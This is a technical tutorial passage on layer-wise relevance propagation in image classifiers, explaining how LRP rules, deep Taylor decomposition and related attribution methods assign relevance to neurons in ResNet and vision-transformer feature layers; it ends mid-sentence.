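# Neuron-level relevance propagation in image classifiers: explaining predictions, reading the roles of units and detecting unfamiliar inputs

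## Image classifiers, their neurons and the idea of relevance

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many successive layers of simple units called neurons. Relevance propagation explains a score by working backwards from the output and dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. For each image, every neuron gets a number that is positive if the neuron pushed the score up and negative if it pushed the score down. Many people know the technique from heatmaps, which carry the division back to the pixels. The numbers for neurons inside the network are also useful, and interpreting them requires knowing the parts of a classifier.

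### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-18 is the smallest of the convolutional networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. For *NERO*, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) retrained it on pictures from inside the digestive tract. In one experiment, it had to distinguish three healthy landmarks: the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach), the Z-line (where the gullet meets the stomach) and the cecum (the start of the large intestine).

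It arrives as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. A neuron in the first layer takes a small window of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds one further number, the bias. Training fixes the weights and biases, and from then on they are the same for every image. What the neuron puts out for a given image is its activation. In networks of this kind the sum usually passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero:

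activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the whole image. Each filter produces a map with one activation per position, called a channel. All the neurons in a channel apply the same filter at different positions, so it makes sense to treat the channel as one unit, and "neuron" in this field often means a whole channel.

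The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels, and produces 64 channels of 112 × 112 values. The later layers go from 56 × 56 values in 64 channels to 28 × 28 in 128, 14 × 14 in 256 and finally 7 × 7 in 512. Kaiming He and colleagues grouped these later layers into blocks and added each block's input back to its output, which made deep networks easier to train. The last ReLU in a block comes after this addition, so no negative value leaves the block.

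Global average pooling then replaces each 7 × 7 map with its mean. The resulting 512 numbers, one per channel, form the feature layer, which is the last layer before the output (many papers call it the "penultimate layer"). A channel's pooled value shows how strongly the channel responded across the whole picture, but not where. It is never negative because the values being averaged are all zero or more.

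The output layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its raw score for a class is the logit:

z = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₅₁₂w₅₁₂ + b

Here a₁ to a₅₁₂ are the activations in the feature layer. Each class has its own 512 weights and its own bias, so the three-class network needs 1,536 weights at this step. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pylorus, Z-line and cecum become probabilities of about 94, 5 and 2 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same result. A class can therefore gain probability because its own logit rose or because the others fell.

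### A feature layer with negative values

Chhetri and colleagues ran the same experiments on a transformer, a network with no convolutional layers after its input stage. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing. The network cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a 224 × 224 picture, and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It then adds one more vector, the class token, written [CLS], which has the same starting value for every image.

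The tokens then pass through a stack of attention layers. In each layer, the network compares each token's query vector with a key vector from every token. The better the match, the more content from the key's token goes into the new version of the querying token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a linear layer computes the logits from the class token alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) observe in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that this forces attention to move information from the patches into the class token during training, because the patches have no other route to the output. Their small model, DeiT-S, has 12 layers and 384 numbers per token. Its feature layer is therefore the class token's 384 values, compared with 512 pooled channels in ResNet-18.

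These 384 values can be negative, and no ReLU is applied between them and the output. In the design of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the step just before the output is a layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean from each entry and rescales the result, so some entries are normally negative.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) shows how much the signs matter in larger relatives of the two networks. Yıldırım took pairs of images from different classes and combined the activation sizes from one image with the signs from the other. At the last block of the transformer ViT-B/16, this moved the prediction to the class of the image that supplied the signs in 91 percent of cases. In ResNet-50, the same swap after a ReLU did almost nothing, since a ReLU never outputs negative values. When each image's activation sizes were instead replaced with the average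 over a batch, ResNet-50 fell to near chance, while the transformer kept an accuracy above 90 percent. So in the feature layer of a ResNet, a strongly active neuron is simply one with a large value. In a transformer, a value of −2 may matter as much as a value of +2, but ranking neurons by raw activation would put it at the bottom.

### Activation, sensitivity and relevance

Attribution assigns scores to the things a model's output depends on. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) classify it by whether the scores go to input features such as pixels, to training examples, or to model components such as neurons. They argue that the techniques are much the same in all three cases. Relevance scores for neurons are a form of component attribution, and they are easy to confuse with two other numbers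 from the same neuron.

A neuron's activation, *a*, is how active it is on a given image. The output's sensitivity to the neuron is how far the logit would move if the activation rose a little. In the output layer, this is the weight, *w*. The neuron's relevance is how much it contributes to the logit for that image. For a linear model, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, define relevance as the product *a* × *w*, which is the neuron's term in the sum that gives the logit.

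A small example with invented numbers shows how the three differ. Its feature layer has only four neurons, and the bias for "pylorus" is 0.2.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "pylorus" (sensitivity) | Relevance for "pylorus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The logit is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. Neuron A is by far the most active, but its weight to this class is zero, so it contributes nothing to the logit. Perhaps it responds to reflections of the endoscope's lamp, which appear in pictures of every class. Neuron C has the largest weight, but the pattern it responds to is missing from the picture. Neuron B accounts for nearly all of the positive contribution, and neuron D counts against the class.

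All this holds only for the pylorus logit, because a relevance score is always computed for a chosen output. If A had a weight of −1 to "cecum", it would lower the cecum logit by 6 and so raise the softmax probability of "pylorus", even though its relevance for the pylorus logit would still be zero.

Sensitivity also cannot explain why a linear model gives two images different scores, because, as Samek and colleagues point out, the model's weights are the same for every image. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use a car detector to explain that sensitivity identifies what would make an image more or less a car, while relevance identifies what makes it a car. They call a feature relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. The version of sensitivity analysis they describe also squares the gradient, which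 discards its sign.

Neurons like A exist in real networks. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examined four channels in a late convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older network. All four respond to buttons or keys, and all four were active on a picture of a remote control. Two that represent round buttons received positive relevance for the class "remote control", while a third, which represents the layout of a computer keyboard, received negative relevance. The fourth, number 446, received none, but it was highly relevant for a different class, "typewriter keyboard". On a picture of a laptop, the signs of the other three channels' relevance nearly reversed. Someone who looked only at activations would have missed these differences and taken the four channels for duplicates.

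Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, showed that activation can be a poor guide to a filter's importance. On 100 photographs, they took the filters in an Inception network that ranked highest on a given measure, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class dropped. Activation had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop. Gradient times activation, the counterpart of *a* × *w* for deeper layers, reached 0.92. Their own measure, conductance, which adds up contributions along a path from a blank image to the real one, reached 0.79.

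The 0.92 is somewhat biased in favor of gradient times activation, as they concede, because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient. In a second test without that bias, they picked a few filters by each measure and trained a new classifier on only those filters to tell five classes apart. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over four such tasks, was 69 percent when the filters were picked by conductance, 57 percent by gradient times activation and 47 percent by activation. Conductance and gradient times activation change order between the tests, but activation comes last in both. Activation also can't show that a neuron counts against a class, because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, whereas its influence on a class can be.

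Newer work makes the same distinction in other models. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and argued that research on its internal components had focused on what they encode and neglected how they drive predictions. They scored components on both and found hundreds that the model unexpectedly relied on, some tied to words with several meanings or to lettering in the picture.

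This definition of relevance is unambiguous only where the network is linear. Samek and colleagues give the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* as a case where it fails, because near the origin the two inputs matter only jointly and the mathematics does not determine how to divide the result between them. Deep networks contain many such interactions, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted definition of an explanation. Propagation rules nevertheless divide the result between inputs, one layer at a time. The difficulty is mostly absent at the feature layer, because a single linear step separates it from the logits.

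### Why stop at neurons

Relevance can be propagated all the way back to the pixels, where it is easy to inspect as a heatmap. The main reason to stop at a hidden layer is that a heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what the network detected there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people, whom it placed in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, the heatmaps all highlighted the region around the eyes, but the channels behind the predictions differed. They responded to large irises and round eyes for the child, to more visible white of the eye and more distinct eyebrows for the young adult, and to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest person. Similarly, a bird classifier's heatmaps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species.

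Achtibat and colleagues tested whether explanations built from individual channels help people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With the channel explanations, participants recognised the border's influence in 89 percent of the cases where there was one and correctly ruled it out in 73 percent of the others. With Grad-CAM, the best of the ordinary heatmap methods, the figures were 75 and 53 percent, and with the worst method participants did no better than guessing. Part of the gain may come from the example images shown with each channel, which the heatmaps lacked. Although participants did best with the channel explanations, they rated them the least clear.

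A neuron's relevance also describes the computation between input and output, which a pixel map leaves out. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) argue that analysing the input alone is not enough to understand how a network reaches a prediction. They define a neuron's relevance as the sum of the contributions of all input-to-output paths that pass through it, scaled so that the contributions of all paths in the network add up to one. A pixel's score adds up the contributions of all paths that start at that pixel, regardless of which neurons they pass through, so two quite different computations can produce the same heatmap.

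Stopping relevance propagation at the feature layer of ResNet-18 gives a list of 512 signed numbers per image, always in the same order. One can compare images by their lists and flag an image whose list resembles none from the training data. One can also use the numbers to edit the network by removing neurons that contribute little or respond to something they should not.

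## How relevance is passed backwards from the output to a neuron

In the feature layer, a neuron's relevance is its term in the sum that gives the logit. Neurons in lower layers have no such term because their activations affect the logit only through other neurons. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns them relevance by dividing the logit one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) as a way to make heatmaps.

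### Contributions and messages

Suppose that every neuron in some layer already has its relevance. Take one of them, *j*, and let *i* be any neuron in the layer below that feeds it. During classification, *i* contributes its activation times the weight of the connection:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ

The total input of *j* is zⱼ, the sum of these contributions plus the bias bⱼ. On the way back, *j* divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

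Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Bach and colleagues call this amount a message. Most neurons feed several others, so a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. The calculation usually starts by setting the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its logit and the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. It then computes the messages and sums them in each layer.

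For example, suppose neuron *j* has relevance 4 and no bias, and neurons P, Q and S contribute 3, 2 and −1 to it. The total input is also 4, so the messages equal the contributions. Suppose the same three neurons contribute 1, 1 and 2 to a second neuron, *k*, which has relevance −2 and no bias. Its messages are −0.5, −0.5 and −1. Adding the messages from *j* and *k* gives P a relevance of 2.5, Q 1.5 and S −2. S receives negative relevance from both because it lowers a neuron that supports the class and raises one that counts against it.

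The relevances of the two upper neurons add up to 4 − 2 = 2, and those of the three lower neurons add up to 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2. Each layer's relevances add up to the start value, a property called conservation, so we can read a relevance of 2.5 as 2.5 units of the logit.

The activation function does not appear in the formula for the messages. It affects only how much *j* contributes to the layer above, and so how much relevance *j* receives. That relevance then passes through the function unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists as the identity rule.

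A bias changes how much relevance reaches the lower neurons. If *j* in the example had a bias of 1, its total input would be 5 and the messages would be 2.4, 1.6 and −0.8. These add up to 3.2, with the remaining 0.8 assigned to the bias. With a bias of −2, the total input falls to 2, the messages double to 6, 4 and −2, and the lower neurons receive 8 units although *j* had only 4. In general, the messages add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). Treating each bias as an extra neuron with an activation of one restores exact conservation, but leaves some relevance on a neuron that does not respond to the image. Bach and colleagues also mention spreading the bias's share over the real neurons.

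Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For *j* this gives 2, 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to 4 as conservation requires, but S now receives positive relevance even though it inhibited *j*. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and most of the later work concerns which rule to use.

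### Five rules applied to one neuron

The table applies the common rules to neuron *j*, which has relevance 4 and no bias. A superscript plus sets negative values to zero, and a superscript minus sets positive values to zero. The sums run over all the neurons *h* that feed into *j*, and any bias counts as another of these neurons.

| Rule | Message Rᵢ←ⱼ | P (3) | Q (2) | S (−1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
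| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ · Rⱼ | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ, with the sign of zⱼ | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕⱼ + γwₕⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ | 2.67 | 1.78 | −0.44 | 4 |
| z⁺ | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2, β = 1 | (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 |

LRP-0 is the basic rule. LRP-ε enlarges the denominator a little, so some relevance disappears (0.8 units here), just as it would with a bias of the same sign as the total input. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive connections (the table assumes all activations are positive). As γ grows, it approaches the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. LRP-αβ divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and requires α − β = 1, so that the two parts add up to Rⱼ. Bach and colleagues wrote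 the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the one in the table. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives z⁺.

The alternatives to LRP-0 exist largely because it produces very large messages when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron has relevance 1 and contributions of 10 and −9.9, its total input is only 0.1, so LRP-0 sends 100 to one neuron and −99 to the other. The messages still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved, but each is about a hundred times the size of the original relevance. LRP-ε with ε = 1 reduces them to about 9.1 and −9 but loses 91 percent of the relevance. The z⁺ rule sends 1 and 0, and LRP-αβ with the values above sends 2 and −1.

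Relevance also grows under LRP-αβ, but more slowly. In the table, the rule turns 4 units of relevance into messages whose absolute values add up to 12, and the next layer can triple them again. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this growth in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values take both signs. With the same α and β, the absolute relevances of the inputs typically added up to 21 times the logit, although the signed relevances of the inputs and biases still added up to the logit itself.

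They also propagated relevance back to the pixels of 200 photographs and measured how much of the logit was assigned to the biases. In VGG-16, the average was 92 percent under LRP-0 and 16 percent under z⁺. The LRP-0 maps were half negative, and their positive and negative values largely cancelled, which left most of the logit to the biases. A method can therefore conserve relevance to within rounding error even when the pixel values add up to very little of the logit.

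Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top of the network, and LRP-ε for fully connected layers and the uppermost convolutions. For the other convolutional layers, where it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of single pixels, they prefer LRP-γ or LRP-αβ. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply to it. In max pooling, all the relevance goes to the largest input. Before applying these rules, they merge each batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear layer, since at test time it only rescales and shifts its input. At the feature layer, LRP-0 gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times its weight.

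### Deep Taylor decomposition

These rules began as plausible ways to divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition, a framework published by Grégoire Montavon and coauthors in 2017, derives most of them from Taylor expansions. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point as a constant plus one term per input. Each term is the input's change from its reference value, multiplied by the function's slope with respect to that input at the reference point. If the function is zero at the reference point, the constant is zero and the terms add up to the function's entire approximate value.

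A single expansion from the logit to the pixels works badly. As Samek and colleagues explain, the function is complicated, its gradients are noisy, and many of the points where it reaches zero look nothing like a real image. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate expansion for each neuron in terms of the layer below. It assumes that the neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant cⱼ. An active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs, so the expansion has no error term and the message is

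Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · wᵢⱼ · cⱼ

where ãᵢ is the activation of *i* at the reference point. Each rule corresponds to a choice of reference point, as neuron *j* shows, with cⱼ = 1:

- For LRP-0, every activation drops to zero, and the messages are the full contributions 3, 2 and −1.
- For LRP-ε with ε = 1, every activation drops to a fifth of its value. The messages are four fifths of the contributions. The neuron's value at this reference point is still 0.8, which is exactly the relevance that the rule loses.
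- For z⁺, P and Q drop to a fifth and S stays where it is. The neuron's input is then 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, and S gets no relevance because it has not moved.
- For LRP-γ with γ = 1, P and Q drop to one ninth and S to five ninths, which also brings the input to zero.

Samek and colleagues attribute the noise of LRP-0 in deep networks to its reference point, the origin, which is far from any activations that a real image produces. The reference point for LRP-ε is closer to those activations, which is a reason to prefer LRP-ε.

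The derivation is weak where it treats the factor cⱼ as constant, which is true only at the output. In lower layers cⱼ depends on the activations, and Samek and colleagues argue only that nested sums dilute this dependence enough to ignore it. The framework also covers LRP-αβ only when β = 0.

### Choosing a reference flow

Gibaru and Nyiri treat the network as a graph in which relevance flows along the connections from the output to the inputs and biases. Their derivation needs no series expansion. A flow is admissible if the relevance entering each hidden neuron equals the relevance leaving it, and if the total equals the logit. Many flows meet these conditions.

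To pick one admissible flow, they take a reference, which is a number for each connection, computed from the forward pass. The reference gives a set of proportions at every neuron. They use relative entropy to measure how far a flow's proportions are from these, and add it up over all neurons, weighted by the amount of relevance each one divides. They prove that exactly one admissible flow minimises the total. This flow divides every neuron's relevance in the proportions of the reference, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference. The contributions zᵢⱼ themselves give LRP-0, their positive parts give z⁺, and a weighted mixture of the normalised positive and negative parts gives LRP-αβ. References with negative entries, such as the one for LRP-0, need an extended definition of relative entropy, which compares absolute values and adds a condition on the signs.

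The minimum is always zero, because some flow follows the reference exactly. The theorem therefore restates proportional division as an optimisation problem, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that it neither singles out a correct reference nor guarantees a faithful result. The theorem does make the rules easier to compare. For example, a reference with no negative entries can only produce relevances with the same sign as the logit, so under z⁺ no neuron can count against a class with a positive logit.

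Measuring the distance differently also leads to a new rule. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which then contribute 4 and 1 to the output. LRP uses only the last step and sends 4 of the 5 units of relevance through the first neuron. If one compares flows connection by connection instead, the best flow takes both steps into account and sends 3.33 units through that neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri call this rule Sinkhorn relevance propagation. It took 22 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 for z⁺, and its results change if one rescales a hidden neuron without changing the network's output.

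Their analysis also showed that LRP-αβ conserves relevance only if every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 receives positive contributions of 3 and 1 and no negative ones. The β part then can't be distributed, and implementations normally drop it. With α = 2, the neuron sends back messages of 6 and 2, which total twice its relevance. In a small network that they work through by hand, this inflates an output of 6 to an input total of 18. They fix the problem by dividing the relevance among whichever contributions exist. For the neuron above, this means using the z⁺ rule, which sends back 3 and 1.

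### When LRP-0 is gradient times input

In many networks, LRP-0 gives the same numbers as multiplying each activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to it, which is a much simpler calculation. Gibaru and Nyiri prove this for networks in which every neuron is a linear, ReLU or max-pooling unit. The proof requires that no hidden linear neuron has a total input of exactly zero, since LRP-0 would then divide by zero. It also requires that the image does not lie on a switching point, where a ReLU's input is exactly zero or two inputs to a max-pooling unit tie for the maximum, because the gradient may not exist there.

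The proof works down from the output. Suppose that the relevance of *j* is its activation times its gradient, aⱼgⱼ, which is true of the output neuron because its gradient is one. The message to *i* is then

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

because an active ReLU has aⱼ = zⱼ. Adding up over all *j* gives aᵢ times the gradient with respect to aᵢ, by the chain rule. Inactive neurons have no relevance and a gradient of zero passes through them, so they drop out of both calculations. A max-pooling unit passes both its relevance and its gradient to the winner.

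With LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network, near-cancellation can produce large messages, but they do not grow without limit. A neuron with a total input of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 has a relevance of only 0.1, so if its contributions are 10 and −9.9, its messages are also 10 and −9.9. But if the second contribution falls to −10.1, the neuron switches off and both messages drop to zero, although the logit has barely changed. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that relevances generally jump at such a point under LRP-0 but not under z⁺. Under any of the rules, they may jump when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling unit.

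The equality fails for smoother activation functions such as GELU, which ConvNeXt and most transformers use, because aⱼ/zⱼ is no longer the slope of the function. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the rank correlation between the relevance and gradient maps was only 0.12. Gibaru and Nyiri also held the scale of each layer normalisation constant for LRP-0, which contributed to the low correlation.

### Skip connections

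In a residual block, relevance arriving from later layers must be split between the block's layers and the skip connection, which carries the block's input past them. Relevance can still be conserved, because the addition that joins the two paths is a linear step with two contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem applies directly, since it requires only that the graph has no loops.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, found that existing LRP implementations often gave unreliable maps for ResNet-50, and proposed two explicit ways to split relevance between a skip connection and the block's layers. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the branches' outputs. Suppose the skip connection carries 3, the layers output −1 and the sum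 has relevance 2. LRP-0 gives 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the layers, symmetric splitting gives 1 and 1, and ratio-based splitting gives 1.5 and 0.5.

All three conserve relevance. Otsuki and colleagues compared the options, including sending everything through the layers, and chose the ratio-based version. As a signed measure of a neuron's role, this version has the same defect as Bach and colleagues' counterexample, because layers that lowered the sum still get positive credit. But Otsuki and colleagues wanted a heatmap of supporting regions, and the z⁺ rule they use within the layers discards negative contributions anyway. They also leave biases out of the denominators, so no relevance is lost there. Finally, they round the pixel values to a few levels to even out the map, so the totals are exact only before that step.

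In networks that allow negative values, the z⁺ rule loses relevance at a skip connection when both branches contribute a negative number, because there is no positive contribution to receive it. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, z⁺ typically lost 45 percent of the logit this way, until Gibaru and Nyiri made it divide such relevance among the negative contributions instead. Their earlier method, from *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), avoids dividing by small numbers by conserving relevance only up to a scale factor. Relevance from the two branches can then be on different scales, so the method has to normalise both before adding them to prevent artefacts in the map.

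### Normalisation and attention

Transformers cause more serious trouble, because some of their layers compute their own weights from the input. Layer normalisation rescales a vector by its own standard deviation. If every input doubles, the standard deviation doubles too and the output stays practically the same. A method based on gradients therefore finds that the inputs together have almost no effect. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact loss under gradient times input:

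Σ R(inputs) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σ R(outputs)

Here Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the relevance remains after one layer.

Attention has the opposite tendency. Its output is a sum of token vectors multiplied by attention weights that also depend on the tokens. In the simplest such product, *u* · *v*, gradient times input assigns *uv* to each factor, so the total is twice the output. For a whole attention head, Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on how the tokens vary together with the scores that determine the attention weights, and that it can give some heads too much or too little relevance.

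Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants once the forward pass is complete. The attention and normalization layers are then linear, so the LRP-0 rule applies. In code, this takes only a few calls to stop the gradient at these quantities, followed by ordinary gradient times input. However, the queries, which help determine which tokens a token attends to, get no relevance through the attention weights. The result therefore accounts for the content that attention moved, but not for why it moved that content rather than other content.

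Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also propagate relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. They expand the softmax by a first-order Taylor approximation, divide the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, and pass relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. The error of the linear approximation goes into a bias term, which absorbs relevance like any other bias. Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a newer method, DAVE, among those that hold the attention weights fixed. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers violated conservation because they ignored the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position.

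Vision transformers that shrink the image in stages add layers for which AttnLRP has no rules, such as those that merge neighbouring patches. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to five such networks, using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. This problem was not visible in the heatmaps, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point, which still tended to fall on the object. This may be tolerable for a heatmap, but it is worse for comparing one neuron's relevance across images, because the numbers no longer represent shares of the logit.

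Nishankar and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each layer into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of the tokens. Merging patches, for example, is a rearrangement followed by a linear map. Each kind of operation has one rule that conserves relevance, so any network built from these operations conserves it too. State-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule.

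## Relevance in the last layer before the output

Only one linear step separates the feature layer from the logits, which makes LRP-0 very simple there. When the start value is the logit zₖ of class *k*, neuron *j* receives

Rⱼ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

The logit cancels, so each neuron's relevance is its activation times its weight. The bias likewise receives a relevance of bₖ, and the relevances of the neurons and the bias sum to the logit.

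The following example has three neurons and three classes, plus the bias as an extra neuron.

| | Activation | Weight to A | Weight to B | Weight to C | Relevance to A | Relevance to B | Relevance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bias | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
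| Logit | | | | | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 50.8, 41.6 and 7.6 percent. The network chooses A, but only narrowly.

The cancellation works only if the denominator is the complete logit, including the bias. The three neurons contribute −0.4 to class C, and the bias raises the logit to −0.2. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would halve every neuron's relevance to C. LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 would remove a third of the relevance to C, but only about 6 percent of the relevance to A, whose logit is larger. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that multiplying by the gradient avoids the problem, because that calculation has no denominator to stabilise.

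### Four other methods that give the same number

Other attribution methods start from quite different ideas. For neuron 1 and logit A, they work as follows:

- Gradient times activation gives 2 × 1 = 2, since the slope of the logit is the weight.
- Integrated gradients moves all the activations in a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to their actual values. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the neuron's change in activation. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the result is again 2.
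- Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit from 1.7 to −0.3, a drop of 2.
- The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It switches the neurons on one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Three neurons have six orders, and neuron 1 adds 2 in all of them.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) states the general result that the first three methods produce exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline. The agreement also extends to groups of neurons. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together lowers logit A by 1.5, which is the sum of their relevances. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the methods they compared predict the effect of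 removing every possible group only if the model behaves linearly. The step from the feature layer to the output is linear as long as the output is a logit.

The methods disagree when explaining the probability of A instead, because softmax is not linear. For neuron 1, gradient times activation gives 0.46, integrated gradients 0.52, zeroing 0.39 and the Shapley value 0.45. The neuron's effect on the probability depends on the other neurons' activations, and each method handles that dependence differently.

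The other assumption is the zero baseline. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every method of this kind compares the prediction with some reference point, even if it does not name one, and the average input is a common alternative to zero. Suppose the average activations over the training images were 1.5, 1 and 1. Relative to that baseline, the relevances to A would be 0.5, 0 and −0.1, which sum to the 0.4 difference between this image's logit and the logit for the average activations. Neuron 3 would count against A because it is less active than average. The methods would still agree with each other if they all used this baseline, but not with LRP-0. Zero is a natural baseline after a ReLU because it means that the neuron did not respond.

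### What happens when the start value changes

All this concerns one logit. Many papers start from something else, often without discussing the choice, and the same activations then produce quite different lists:

| Start value | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| All three logits | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| All three probabilities | 1.165 | 0.014 | −0.105 | −0.074 | 1 |
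| Logit A minus logit B | 1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logit A minus the mean logit | 1.6 | −0.767 | −0.167 | 0.033 | 0.7 |

Starting from all the logits adds up a neuron's relevance to every class. The activation is the same for each class, so the result is the activation times the sum of the neuron's weights. In the example, these sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 for every image. The list of relevances is therefore the list of activations with each entry multiplied by a fixed number, regardless of which class the network chose. Neuron 2 gets 0.8 even though it counts against A, because its support for B and C is larger. The bias relevance is 0.2 for every image, so it cannot help distinguish between images.

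Starting from the probabilities causes a different problem. LRP-0 still divides each class's relevance in proportion to the contributions to its logit, but the amount to be divided is now pₖ instead of zₖ, so the two no longer cancel:

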